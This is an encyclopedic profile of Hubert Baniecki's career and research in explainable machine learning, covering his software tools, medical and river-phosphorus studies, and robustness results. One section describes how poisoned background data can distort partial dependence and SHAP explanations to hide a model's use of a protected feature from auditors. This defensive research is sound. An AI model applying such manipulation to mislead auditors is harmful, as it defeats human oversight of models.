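# Hubert Baniecki: career and research in explainable machine learning

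## Education, research groups and the ideas behind the work

Hubert Baniecki is a Polish computer scientist who works on explainable machine learning (also called explainable AI or XAI), a set of methods that show people why a trained model produces its outputs. He earned his first two degrees in data science at Warsaw University of Technology and began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Warsaw in October 2022. Since his student days he has worked in the research group of his supervisor, the statistician Przemysław Biecek.

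Much of his research concerns how explanations go wrong. On the staff page of Biecek's group, he describes his main interest as explainable machine learning "with particular emphasis on adversarial attacks & explanation evaluation". An adversarial attack here is a deliberate change to the data or the model that makes an explanation misleading. Evaluation means measuring how accurate and stable an explanation is.

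### Explaining a model from the outside

Some models, such as linear regressions, need little explaining. A linear regression that predicts the length of a hospital stay has one coefficient for each feature (an input variable such as age or blood pressure), so anyone can read off how much ten more years of age add to the prediction. A collection of several hundred decision trees has no such coefficients, and neither does a neural network with millions of weights. An engineer can inspect every weight in the network and still not know why one patient got a high score. People in the field call this kind of model a black box because nobody can follow how it works, even though its contents are often fully visible.

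One way around the difficulty is post-hoc explanation, which an analyst computes after the model has been trained. The analyst feeds the unchanged model altered inputs and observes how its outputs change. Because this requires only inputs and outputs, the same tool works on a set of decision trees and on a neural network. Researchers call such tools model-agnostic. In the announcement for a talk he gave as a student, Baniecki described the main concept of XAI tools as using "model-agnostic post hoc explanations to visualize black-box model complex behaviour".

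A post-hoc explanation is a simplified description of a model, and it can be inaccurate. The analyst also has to decide which inputs to alter and what to replace them with, and different reasonable choices can produce different explanations of the same model.

Partial dependence shows how this plays out. It is the model's average prediction as one feature is varied and the others keep the values found in a data sample. For a model $f$, a feature $s$ and a sample of $n$ records, the partial dependence at the value $z$ is

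$$PD_s(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(z,\; x^{(i)}_{-s}\right)$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-s}$ stands for all the features of record $i$ except $s$. Suppose that the sample holds 1,000 patients and the feature is age. The analyst overwrites every patient's age with 40, runs the model on the altered records and averages the 1,000 predictions. Doing the same for 41, 42 and so on gives a curve of predicted risk against age.

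The formula has two well-known weaknesses. Overwriting one feature can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old who has smoked for thirty years, and the model's predictions for them count as much as its predictions for real patients. Averaging can also cancel out effects that are large for every individual. If a model multiplies two features, and the second is +1 for half the records and −1 for the other half, the partial dependence of the first feature is zero everywhere, even though increasing that feature raises half the predictions and lowers the other half.

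The curve that an explanation method produces depends on both the model and the sample the method averages over, which researchers call the background data. Someone can therefore change the curve by changing this data, without changing the model. Baniecki's work on manipulating explanations starts from that fact.

### Dividing up a single prediction

Partial dependence describes a model's behaviour over a whole population. A patient with a high risk score will more likely want to know which of her own features produced it. Feature attribution addresses that question by assigning each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction.

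The most common way to calculate these numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a total among players who earned it together. A player's share, called the Shapley value, is the average amount the player adds when the players join one at a time, taken over all possible orders of joining. In machine learning the features are the players, and the total is the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

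Suppose that feature A alone adds 10 to a prediction, B alone adds 20, and both together add 50. There are only two orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 50 |

So A gets 20 and B gets 30. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, with $v(S)$ for what a subset $S$ adds by itself, the general formula is

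$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who always contribute the same get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

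Those conditions determine how to split the total but not what $v$ should be, because most models cannot run with a feature missing. SHAP, the family of feature attribution methods that treat input features as players and compute Shapley values, includes several ways to define $v$. A common one fixes the features in $S$ at the patient's values, fills in the rest from background data, averages the predictions and subtracts the model's overall average. With a single feature in $S$, this equals the height of the partial dependence curve at the patient's value minus the average prediction. The choice of background data therefore matters here too.

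The amount of computation is also a problem. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, and each subset needs a separate average over the background data. In practice, programs sample some of the subsets and some of the data, so the user sees an estimate with its own error.

Shapley values also do not show how features interact. In the example, A adds 10 alone and B adds 20 alone, but together they add 50. The extra 20 is their interaction, the part of the features' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits it evenly, which brings A to 20 and B to 30. A second model in which A alone adds 20, B alone adds 30 and both add 50 has no interaction, yet its Shapley values are the same, so those values alone cannot distinguish the two models. Baniecki's more recent work with colleagues in Germany uses scores for groups of features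 to show the difference.

### Warsaw and MI2.AI

Baniecki entered the field as a research software engineer in Biecek's group, where he worked on software tools in R and Python while still a data science student. He finished his bachelor's degree in 2021 and his master's in 2022. In 2021 he also published a paper on dalex, a Python package for examining models, with Biecek and group members Wojciech Kretowicz, Piotr Piątyszek and Jakub Wiśniewski.

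The group is MI2.AI, pronounced "M-I-square" and earlier known as MI² DataLab. Biecek formed it in 2016. He is a professor at both Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw, and the group spans the two. On his personal page, *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, Biecek calls the members "model science enthusiasts", mostly from the two universities' mathematics and computer science departments. His best-known contributions include DALEX, the R package that came before the Python one.

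Students do much of the group's work. Of the 21 members on an undated version of its staff page, eight were studying for a bachelor's or master's degree and another eight, including Baniecki, for a doctorate. The group's outside collaborators at that point included several physicians, a political scientist and an information designer. Some of Baniecki's publications need collaborators who can judge a medical prediction. Two of the physicians, Patryk Szatkowski and Przemysław Bombiński, wrote a 2025 article with him, Biecek and the doctoral student Bartłomiej Sobieski on predicting the time until a medical event. Biecek lists it among the group's work on explaining survival models.

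Baniecki started his doctorate on 1 October 2022. The University of Warsaw's *Lista osób przyjętych do Szkoły Doktorskiej Nauk Ścisłych i Przyrodniczych* (2023), the admissions list of its doctoral school for the exact and natural sciences, lists Biecek as his planned supervisor. Baniecki was one of three people in mathematics and computer science whom the school admitted above its regular limit, in addition to eighteen admitted within it.

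Baniecki's main grant was PLN 231,550, a little over EUR 50,000, for a project he leads at Warsaw University of Technology, "Interpretable machine learning models for prediction in medical applications" (translated title). The Polish government awarded it under "Pearls of Science" (*Perły nauki*), a programme for young researchers. The project is one of 98 in the Ministry of Education and Science's list, *Wnioski zakwalifikowane do finansowania w ramach programu pod nazwą „Perły nauki”*, which covers subjects from battery chemistry to theatre. The awards ranged from PLN 112,200 to PLN 240,000, so his was near the top.

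The grant has also supported work outside medicine. Baniecki credits it in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), a paper on models that score how well an image and a text match.

### Visits to Munich and Pisa

Baniecki made three research visits abroad during his doctorate. The first, in 2024, was to the group of Bernd Bischl, a professor of statistics and machine learning at LMU Munich. That year the two published a paper with Biecek and Bischl's colleague Giuseppe Casalicchio on how much explanations such as partial dependence change when the data or the model changes slightly.

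Baniecki returned to LMU in March 2025, this time as a guest of Eyke Hüllermeier, whose group works on Shapley values and interactions. His formal host was project C03 of TRR 318, an explainability research centre funded by the German Research Foundation. He had already worked with the group on the 2024 paper about shapiq, an open-source package that computes Shapley interactions. Maximilian Muschalik, a member of the group, was the paper's first author, and Baniecki was the second.

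In an interview with TRR 318 after the stay, Baniecki said that he, Muschalik, Fabian Fumagalli and Hüllermeier had looked into using Shapley interactions to explain vision-language models, which take in an image and a text together. He gave the example of a picture of a bird with a caption about its feathers and colour, where a user would want to know which parts of the picture go with which words. Scoring each part separately cannot show this, because a match depends on the part of the picture and the words together. He said one key result of the month was making shapiq handle deep learning problems more efficiently, and the group planned to add its new algorithm to the package.

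Baniecki said the collaboration was special because "we essentially completed two months of work in just one", which he attributed to the intensive pace and close coordination. He said the work "wouldn't have been possible" without Fumagalli's knowledge of game theory, and that discussions with Hüllermeier had helped to widen the project. He also gave a seminar on a paper that ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had selected as a spotlight.

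Baniecki was a guest speaking to his hosts' website, so he was likely to be generous. Still, the pace he described fits what followed, since the paper on vision-language encoders, whose authors include Muschalik and Fumagalli, was out by August.

The third visit, in late 2025, was to Riccardo Guidotti, who works on explainable AI at the University of Pisa.

### START scholarship, the Centre for Credible AI and present position

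In May 2025 Baniecki won a START scholarship from the Foundation for Polish Science, a one-year award for researchers under 30. Polskie Radio's *Awards for Polish research talent* (2025) reported 725 applications for 100 scholarships, each worth PLN 30,000 (about EUR 7,000). The foundation's reviewers judge candidates from all disciplines on what they have already achieved, so the award reflects his general record as a young scientist and doesn't establish whether a particular XAI method works.

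Baniecki listed five papers from 2021 to 2024 in *Lista publikacji*, the publication list in the foundation's file on him. He is first author of four, all written with Biecek: the dalex paper, the paper with Bischl, an article with Dariusz Parzych on exploring a model through a sequence of explanations, and one with Kretowicz on falsifying partial dependence by tampering with data. The fifth is the shapiq paper, which Biecek did not co-author.

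Later that year Baniecki gained a second affiliation, as an interpretability researcher at the Centre for Credible AI. Warsaw University of Technology opened the centre on 7 October 2025, with the Foundation for Polish Science as a partner and Biecek as director. Its scope is broader than MI2.AI's. According to its *Our team* page, the centre has four lines of work: testing and controlling models that combine text, images and other data; people's trust in AI systems; the life sciences; and models that respect the laws of physics.

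In December 2025 the centre reported that he and Sobieski had presented their work at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in San Diego. The University of Warsaw has also counted both men among its NeurIPS authors, which is unsurprising given that their supervisor holds chairs at two institutions in the city.

Biecek expected Baniecki to defend his doctorate in 2026. Biecek lists thesis titles for the group members who have finished, including four who finished in 2025, but none yet for Baniecki. The latest dated account of Baniecki's plans is from April 2026, when he was using his website to look for postdoctoral posts starting in 2027.

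## Software for examining models and its use in medicine and hydrology

The earliest entry in Baniecki's list of *publications* is modelStudio, a package for the programming language R that he and Biecek released in 2019. Most explanation tools of the time required programming skills, which excluded many of the people a model affects. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) describes modelStudio as a way to avoid that requirement. The package automatically computes a set of explanations for a trained model and saves them as an HTML file, which opens in a browser as a dashboard. Users can pick a case and a feature from menus, rearrange the panels and compare the explanations with plots of the data. The file needs no server, so an analyst can send it to a colleague.

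Python users had separate packages for explanations and for fairness, and each modelling library handled data and predictions in its own way. Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2020) wrote the Python package *dalex* to provide one interface for all of them, building on what the group had learned from its R package DALEX. Their paper on it appeared in a journal in 2021.

### A session in dalex

Suppose an analyst has trained a model to predict which passengers survived the Titanic. She first wraps it with `dx.Explainer(model, X, y)`, where `X` contains the passengers' features and `y` records whether they survived. After that, the commands are the same for any kind of model. The wrapper also stores `X` as background data, so the choice of `X` affects later explanations.

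The function `predict_parts` explains the prediction for one passenger. It returns either Shapley values or a break-down, an attribution that adds the features in a single order and so takes less computation. The function `predict_profile` shows how the prediction would change if this passenger had paid a different fare and everything else stayed the same. The result is called a ceteris paribus curve, and averaging such curves over many passengers gives partial dependence.

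She then examines the model as a whole. `model_performance` measures how good the predictions are. `model_parts` calculates permutation importance by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and recording how much worse the predictions get. `model_profile` draws partial dependence curves.

To check fairness, the analyst gives `model_fairness` a group label for each passenger, such as "young woman" or "old man". The `fairness_check` method then compares error rates and other measures across the groups and describes the result in words. One of these measures is the false positive rate, which here means the share the model marked as survivors among passengers who died. Baniecki and his co-authors left out individual fairness, the idea that a model should treat similar people alike, because researchers had not settled how to measure it.

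Each explanation comes as a table and a plot, and one plot can show several models side by side. Arena, a live dashboard, also compares models this way and covers the full range of methods. These tools do not remove the methods' weaknesses. For example, a partial dependence curve from dalex can still average predictions for passengers with combinations of traits that could not occur.

The package won Baniecki the 2022 John M. Chambers Statistical Software Award. The American Statistical Association's award page lists only him, although the paper has five authors. The award is for software developed by students and is named after the designer of S, the language on which R is based. Earlier winners include Hadley Wickham and the developers of XGBoost. Under the current rules, judges consider relevance to statistical practice, ease of use, clarity and elegance, and prefer entries "grounded in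 software design rather than calculation". The prize is therefore good evidence that dalex is well designed, but weak evidence that its explanations are accurate.

These tools date from before 2025, and there is little evidence about how well they have been maintained. The MaRDI portal's catalogue of mathematical software dates the last update of the R package *DALEX*, version 2.4.3, to 15 January 2023. Baniecki is one of the package's three authors. Catalogues can lag behind releases, so work on the package may have continued after that date.

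### Why one explanation is not enough

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek argue that it is a mistake to ask which explanation method is best, because each method shows one aspect of a model, and someone who sees only that aspect can easily draw the wrong conclusion. They add that an explanation tends to raise a new question, which a different method has to answer.

They illustrate this with a model that estimates the market value of footballers from data for the video game FIFA 20. The model values Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million. An attribution shows that his reactions and ball control add the most to this estimate and that age is the only feature that lowers it. A ceteris paribus curve shows his estimated value varying more than threefold between the youngest and oldest ages. A histogram then shows that most players in the data are younger than Ronaldo, so the model may be unreliable at his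 age. Partial dependence shows that the pattern holds across players, with the average estimate falling about fivefold with age when skills are held fixed.

The "grammar" of the title is a set of rules for which explanation can usefully follow another. Baniecki and his colleagues sort methods by what they explain (the data, the whole model or one prediction) and by how (the contributions of features, the response to changing one feature, or the distribution of values). They write the permitted sequences as a context-free grammar, the kind of rule system that defines valid statements in a programming language. The rules come from earlier literature and the group's own experience, so they are closer to codified practice than to an experimental finding.

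The user study tested part of the idea. It used data on 390 patients with COVID-19 in a Polish hospital and a model that predicted whether they would develop acute kidney injury. Thirty participants each judged whether the model's predictions for 12 patients were right. Six of the 12 predictions were wrong. For each patient, participants saw three screens, each adding to the one before, and could change their answer at every screen.

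| Explanations on the screen | Correct judgements | "Definitely" yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| One break-down | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| Plus a ceteris paribus curve for the most important feature | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| Plus Shapley values and a second ceteris paribus curve | 65.8% | 35.3% |

"I don't know" answers fell from 12.8% on the first screen to 5.2% on the third. The gains in accuracy and confidence were both statistically significant. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came with the second screen. The third added about two percentage points on average and made judgements worse for three of the 12 patients, while participants' confidence kept rising. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the effort of taking in so many explanations.

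The study can show that people with some training in machine learning did better on this task after seeing more than one explanation, but not how much of the gain came from the explanations, because no comparison group spent the same extra time on the first screen. It also didn't test whether showing the plots in sequence matters, since no group saw all four together from the start. Three experts had chosen the 12 cases based on how well they agreed with each other about them, which probably made the explanations look clearer than usual. Most participants were third- or fourth-year university students, so the results don't show how physicians would do. The paper proposes studying physicians next, along with people using a real dashboard instead of fixed screens.

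### Explaining predictions that change over time

Many medical models are survival models, which predict the time $T$ until an event such as death or discharge from hospital. Their data are often censored, meaning that for some patients the event had not happened when observation ended. A survival model usually returns a survival function rather than a single number. This function, $S(t) = P(T > t)$, gives the probability that the event has not happened by time $t$.

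A feature can affect different parts of that curve differently. An operation may raise the risk of death in the first month and lower it for years afterwards. If an explanation gives the operation one overall score, the two effects can cancel out and make the operation look unimportant. The standard statistical model, Cox proportional hazards, avoids this problem by assuming that each feature multiplies the risk by the same factor at all times. Machine-learning models such as random survival forests, which average many decision trees, do not need that assumption, so explanations of them have to show how a feature's effect changes over time.

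Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, did this by calculating Shapley values separately at each time point. Mateusz Krzyziński was first author and Baniecki third of four. Each feature $d$ gets a curve of contributions $\phi_t(x,d)$, and at every time the contributions add up to the prediction:

$$\hat{S}(t,x) = e_t + \sum_{d}\phi_t(x,d)$$

Here $e_t$ is the model's average prediction at time $t$. Suppose the average survival probability is 0.95 at one month and 0.60 at five years. For one patient, the operation might contribute −0.12 at one month and +0.18 at five years, while age contributes +0.02 and −0.03. Her predicted survival probability is then 0.85 at one month and 0.75 at five years. To rank features, the method adds up the absolute size of each feature's contribution over time, so early harm and later benefit do not cancel.

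The team tested it on 1,000 artificial records in which one feature had an effect that changed sign over time. For a random survival forest, that feature's contribution switched sign in 95% of records. For a Cox model it never switched, which is the correct explanation because the model can't represent such an effect. But the contribution of a feature that was almost pure noise also switched sign in 48% of the forest's explanations, so a change of sign means little when the contribution is close to zero.

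They also compared SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME, an earlier method that approximates the model near one patient with a Cox model. On two artificial datasets with known importance rankings, SurvSHAP(t) had rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.75 with the true ranking, against 0.76 and 0.45 for SurvLIME. In records of 299 heart-failure patients from Pakistan, it showed for one patient that ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, mattered more to the prediction as time went on. The main practical drawback is computing time, since an already slow calculation has to cover many time points.

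The R package survex made the method easier to use. Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) modelled its commands on those of DALEX, so `predict_parts` returns SurvSHAP(t) curves by default and `model_profile` draws partial dependence over time. Baniecki was fourth of six authors. The package automatically recognised more than 30 kinds of survival model and replaced the group's older, unmaintained package, survxai. At publication, survex could handle only one type of event, so it did not suit studies in which patients might either recover or die. Other researchers had already used it on models of pancreatic cancer and of mortality risk from body scans.

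### Hospital stays and medical devices

Baniecki led the group's study of how long patients stay in hospital, *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare* (Baniecki, Sobieski and colleagues, 2023). The study used chest X-rays and radiology reports from 1,235 patients at a Warsaw university hospital. Half of the stays lasted a week or less after the X-ray, but the longest was 330 days. Two radiologists turned the written reports into 17 yes-or-no features, such as fluid around the lungs, and software extracted 76 measurements from the images.

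Prediction was possible but difficult. The best model, which used boosted decision trees, reached a C-index of 0.668. The C-index measures how well a model orders patients correctly, and random guessing scores 0.5. A Cox model with the same features scored 0.645, and boosted trees with only age and sex scored 0.582.

The team then explained a version of the model trained on age, sex and the radiologists' features. The most important feature was whether medical devices, such as tubes or heart-monitor leads, were visible on the X-ray. Visible devices raised the predicted probability of still being in hospital after 20 days by 0.25 on average. The team called this an evident and potentially harmful bias, because the model was using the devices as a stand-in for how ill the patient was.

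The explanation shows that the model relied on the devices, but not whether this is harmful. Sicker patients have more tubes, so the feature is informative. However, a hospital that uses monitors more freely could get misleading predictions from the same model. Testing it in a second hospital would help show whether this happens.

### What a CT model looks at

The next medical project concerned segmentation, in which a model labels every point of a scan as heart, rib, lung and so on. Maciej Chrabąszcz and Baniecki contributed equally to it. A three-dimensional CT scan can have 512 points, or voxels, along each side. Explaining 17 labels at every voxel would then produce more than two billion attributions for one scan, too many for a person to read.

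In *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024), Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues reduced a segmentation model's attributions to a small table. For each label, they calculated the share of total attribution that fell inside each organ, then averaged the shares over many scans. The table shows, for example, how much the model uses the heart to find the pulmonary vein.

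To choose an attribution method, they first compared gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each voxel, with a version of SHAP that switches whole regions on and off. They checked accuracy by blanking out voxels and comparing the change in output with the attributions. They chose SmoothGrad, a gradient method, which had correlations of 0.33 and 0.31 on the two datasets. SHAP's correlations were no higher than 0.16, and it took several times longer. SmoothGrad's correlations are still modest, and its errors carry over into the tables built from it.

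The team trained a model on a public dataset, then applied the method to it using 32 public scans and 127 private ones. The model mostly used the ribs themselves to find ribs, but it used the heart and lungs to find the pulmonary vein. In the radiologists' reports for patients with unusual attribution patterns for the lower right lung, the researchers found serious changes in or near that lung. They suggested adding more such cases to the training data. On the public scans, unusual patterns were also related to segmentation accuracy, so they might help flag poor results when no correct answer is available. The team did not test whether radiologists find the tables useful.

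### Phosphorus in American rivers

Baniecki studied rivers with hydrologists and environmental engineers. Their paper had eight authors. Wei Zhi was first and Baniecki second, and only Baniecki was affiliated with a machine-learning group. In *Increasing phosphorus loss despite widespread concentration decline in US rivers*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Zhi, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) studied how much phosphorus washes off the land. Phosphorus is an essential fertiliser with limited reserves, and in rivers it feeds algae that use up the oxygen.

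The 430 rivers in the study had phosphorus measurements for less than 2% of days on average, so the team trained a neural network on weather, river flow and basin characteristics, then used it to estimate daily values from 1980 to 2019. Concentrations fell in 60% of the rivers and rose in 28%. Yet total phosphorus lost from the land across the contiguous United States grew by 6.5% per decade, largely because rivers carried more water. Urban rivers improved most, while concentrations in agricultural rivers mostly rose.

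To see what drove the predictions, Zhi and colleagues used integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that adds up the network's gradients as the input moves in small steps from zero to its actual value. They averaged the absolute results over all rivers and days, and river flow, the date and maximum temperature ranked highest. This analysis is the part of the paper closest to Baniecki's other research, but the findings on phosphorus trends come from the network's estimates and do not depend on the analysis.

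Flow was bound to matter for predicting the total amount of phosphorus, because that amount is concentration multiplied by flow. The date stands in for everything that changed over 40 years but wasn't in the data, including farming practices and wastewater treatment. Its high rank suggests that such changes mattered, but can't show which ones did.

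## Manipulation, robustness and estimation error in explanations

An explanation can mislead because someone distorted it, it shifts when the data or the model changes slightly, or it was computed from too few records. Baniecki has worked on all three problems, each of which depends heavily on the background data.

The earlier example of a model that multiplies two features shows why. For $f(x,z) = x \cdot z$, the partial dependence on $x$ is $x\,\bar{z}$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z$ in the background data. The curve was flat because $z$ was −1 in half the records and +1 in the other half, so $\bar{z}$ was 0. If $z$ is 0 in half the records and 2 in the other half, $\bar{z}$ is 1 and the curve rises with slope 1. Both curves are correct averages for the same model, but the first suggests that $x$ has no effect and the second that each unit of $x$ adds one unit to the prediction.

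SHAP depends on background data in the same way. *Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021), which Baniecki co-wrote, explains a model's estimate of the market value of Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper whose reflexes scored 82. His reflexes raised the estimate when he was compared with all footballers, raised it less when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. Only the last comparison helps a goalkeeper who wants to know what to improve. The paper concludes that an explanation means little unless the analyst also says which data it used.

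### Distorting an explanation on purpose

Someone who controls the background data can exploit this dependence. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) showed that changing the data can bend a partial dependence curve towards a chosen shape while the model stays the same. The paper appeared at a conference in 2022.

One example was a model that predicts heart attacks and is not supposed to use the patient's sex. One altered dataset led to an explanation that hid the model's use of sex, and another led to one that exaggerated it. The altered features had nearly the same distributions as the originals, so the team argued that a person looking through the data might not notice the changes, though they did not test whether an auditor would.

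Neural networks, support vector machines and deep decision trees were the easiest models to misrepresent, while random forests were fairly resistant. On the heart data, as the number of trees rose from 10 to 320, the distance between the true and the distorted curve grew from 1 to 321 (in scaled units) for boosted trees and fell from 62 to 13 for random forests. A random forest averages its trees, so its predictions become steadier as it grows, whereas boosting adds trees that fit the data ever more closely.

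SHAP has the same weakness. In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) introduced an algorithm that changes SHAP explanations for any type of model by altering tabular data, and tested it on healthcare and finance tasks. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), routine data preparation choices, such as grouping a continuous feature into ranges, can also change how important a feature appears in SHAP explanations. A vendor could use these choices to make a protected feature such as race seem less important.

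For these attacks, Baniecki and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the dataset freely and that the auditor never sees the original. Both conditions can hold when a company supplies the model and the data for its own audit, but not when the auditor collects the data independently or can trace records to their source. The papers are therefore a good argument for auditors to obtain their own data, but they are not evidence that companies are deceiving auditors. Baniecki and his co-authors wrote that they sincerely hoped nobody was doing this in practice. They also proposed that analysts run the same search on their own explanation to see how much it could change.

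### A classification of attacks and defences

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers and groups attacks mainly by what the attacker changes. The survey appeared in a journal in 2024.

| What the attacker changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| The data | The explanation changes, while the model stays the same |
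| The model | The explanation changes, while predictions on real data stay about the same |
| Both | A hidden trigger in an input changes the explanation, the prediction or both |
| The explanation itself | Users see a summary that matches the model's predictions but misrepresents its reasons |

Some defences change the explanation method. One averages the results of several methods, which helps because an attacker usually targets only one method. Others restrict SHAP to realistic records, or detect and remove abnormal ones. Other defences change the model, for instance by training a neural network so that similar inputs get similar explanations. A few defences guarantee mathematically that no misleading explanation exists within a set range of changes.

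The survey also lists attacks that no defence clearly addressed at the time, including hidden triggers, attacks on explanations of language models, and the group's own attack on partial dependence. No one had studied attackers who know which defence is in place and try to get around it, so the defences may work less well than reported.

Researchers already test predictions against deliberately altered inputs, and Baniecki and Biecek argue in their survey that explanations need similar security testing. People use explanations to find a model's faults and decide whether to trust it, now including in settings where someone may gain from misleading them. Baniecki and Biecek recommend shared software and benchmarks for this testing, and a public record of harm that explanations have caused. Human judgement is a weak safeguard against manipulated explanations, which deceived many of the 140 people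 in one experiment they describe. The participants gave 3,500 answers on whether a model had judged film reviews correctly.

Baniecki had already taken this position as a research software engineer, when he called for a requirement to "evaluate explainability performance, the same as we evaluate model performance" in *Adversarial Attacks on Explainable AI*, an article for the website KDnuggets. The survey also raises a legal concern that a company could practise "XAI-washing" by using inauthentic explanations to appear to meet legal requirements. It leaves open how such attacks fit under rules such as the EU's AI Act. Baniecki does not appear to have made public statements about wider AI risk or governance.

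Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) funded the survey through a project led by Biecek. The project's goals, according to NCN's summary, *ARES*, are to find the weaknesses of current explanations and to develop explanations that resist manipulation. The same grant funded the two papers on stability and accuracy that Baniecki wrote with Casalicchio and Bischl in Munich.

### How far a small change can move a curve

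An explanation can also change without anyone intending it, for example when a hospital's patients get older or an engineer retrains a model. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on how much partial dependence and two related curves can change.

Their first result covers changes in the data. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the distributions of the other features before and after the change, and let $B$ be the largest absolute value that the model can output. Then at any value $v$ of the feature,

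$$\left|PD(v;\,p) - PD(v;\,p')\right| \le 2B \cdot d_{TV}(p, p')$$

$d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound holds because the gap between the curves is the average of the model's output weighted by $p - p'$. The output never exceeds $B$ in size, and the absolute differences between $p$ and $p'$ add up to $2d_{TV}$.

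The model $f(x,z) = x \cdot z$ can reach this limit. If $x$ and $z$ both lie between −1 and 1, then $B = 1$. If half the records have $z = -1$ and half have $z = +1$, switching 5% of all records from −1 to +1 produces a total variation distance of 0.05 and raises the average of $z$ from 0 to 0.10. The curve at $x = 1$ therefore moves by 0.10, which equals the limit. For a model that outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, the true maximum is half as large because the outputs span half the range.

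The second result covers changes in the model. Partial dependence cannot move by more than the largest change in any single prediction. If retraining changes no prediction by more than 0.03, the curve moves by at most 0.03. But this limit must also hold for predictions about the impossible patients that partial dependence can create, so two models can make the same prediction for every real patient and still have different partial dependence curves.

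Conditional dependence avoids this problem by averaging only over records whose feature value is close to $v$. A third method, accumulated local effects, also uses nearby records, but it measures how much the prediction changes across each short interval of the feature and adds up the changes. Its limit depends on how steep the model is rather than how large its outputs are. The limit loosens towards the feature's highest values because the errors add up too. The limit for data changes does not apply to decision trees, because their predictions jump from one value to another.

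The experiments used trained neural networks from OpenXAI, a public benchmark. To test the effect of data changes, the team added random noise to three datasets and also searched for the most damaging changes. The search could drastically change the curves in most cases on the diabetes dataset, but often could not on an artificial one. On average, partial dependence was more stable than conditional dependence, even though conditional dependence avoids impossible combinations of feature values.

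To test the effect of model changes on six datasets, the team added random noise to the networks' weights, layer by layer. This damages the model, so a faithful explanation should change. Partial and conditional dependence did, but accumulated local effects often changed much less. A stable explanation is therefore not always a good one, because it may be insensitive to the model.

These limits are worst cases, and actual changes may be much smaller. The limits are also hard to apply exactly because Baniecki and colleagues could only approximate the total variation distance. They say approximation errors may have affected their results.

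### Compress then explain

Even with unmanipulated data and a fixed model, an explanation may be inaccurate because it was computed from a small sample. Suppose again that $z$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The true partial dependence on $x$ is flat, but in a random sample of 100 records the average of $z$ typically differs from zero by about 0.1, which tilts the curve. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 requires 10,000 records, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

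Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, suggest choosing the records more carefully. Their procedure, "compress then explain", works as follows:

1. Take the full dataset of $n$ records.
2. Use an existing algorithm called kernel thinning to pick about $\sqrt{n}$ of them whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full data.
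3. Run the usual explanation method, such as SHAP, with these records as background data.

Kernel thinning measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between the two samples' averages over a family of smooth functions. In the example above, it would favour a sample with nearly equal numbers of −1 and +1. The team proved that the error in the model's averaged output is at most a constant times this discrepancy, so a more representative sample should give a better explanation.

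To measure the error, they computed each explanation from a full validation dataset and treated the result as correct. They then compared it with explanations from equally sized random and compressed samples, repeating each test 33 times. The table shows how much compression reduced the error for SHAP and for SAGE, which uses Shapley values to measure each feature's importance over a whole dataset.

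| Prediction task | Lower error in SHAP | Lower error in SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 37% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 38% |
| Artificial data | 38% | 42% |
| Late loan payment | 39% | 40% |
| Credit repayment | 39% | 21% |

The results also varied about half as much between repetitions. Further tests brought the total to more than 50 datasets, and in these tests random sampling often needed two to three times as many records to match the compressed sample's accuracy. Picking typical records by clustering often gave larger errors than compression.

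Reducing 20,000 records to 128 added less than a second of computing time on a personal computer. Computing SHAP for about 9,000 records with 128 background records took 30 minutes, roughly a sixtieth of the time needed with the full data.

Baniecki and colleagues add that steadier estimates make it harder for a researcher to try several random samples and report the most convenient explanation. However, compression only brings the result closer to what the full dataset would give, so if someone has tampered with that dataset, a representative sample will reproduce the distortion. Compression also does not solve the problem of impossible records, and it can be difficult to use with categorical features.

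### Models built to be interpretable

Some critics of post-hoc explanation think it is better to build models that people can understand directly. One such design for images, the prototype network, stores patches from its training images as prototypes, compares parts of a new image with them and bases its decision on the matches. A user can then see, for example, that the network recognised a bird because its wing resembles the wing of a known species.

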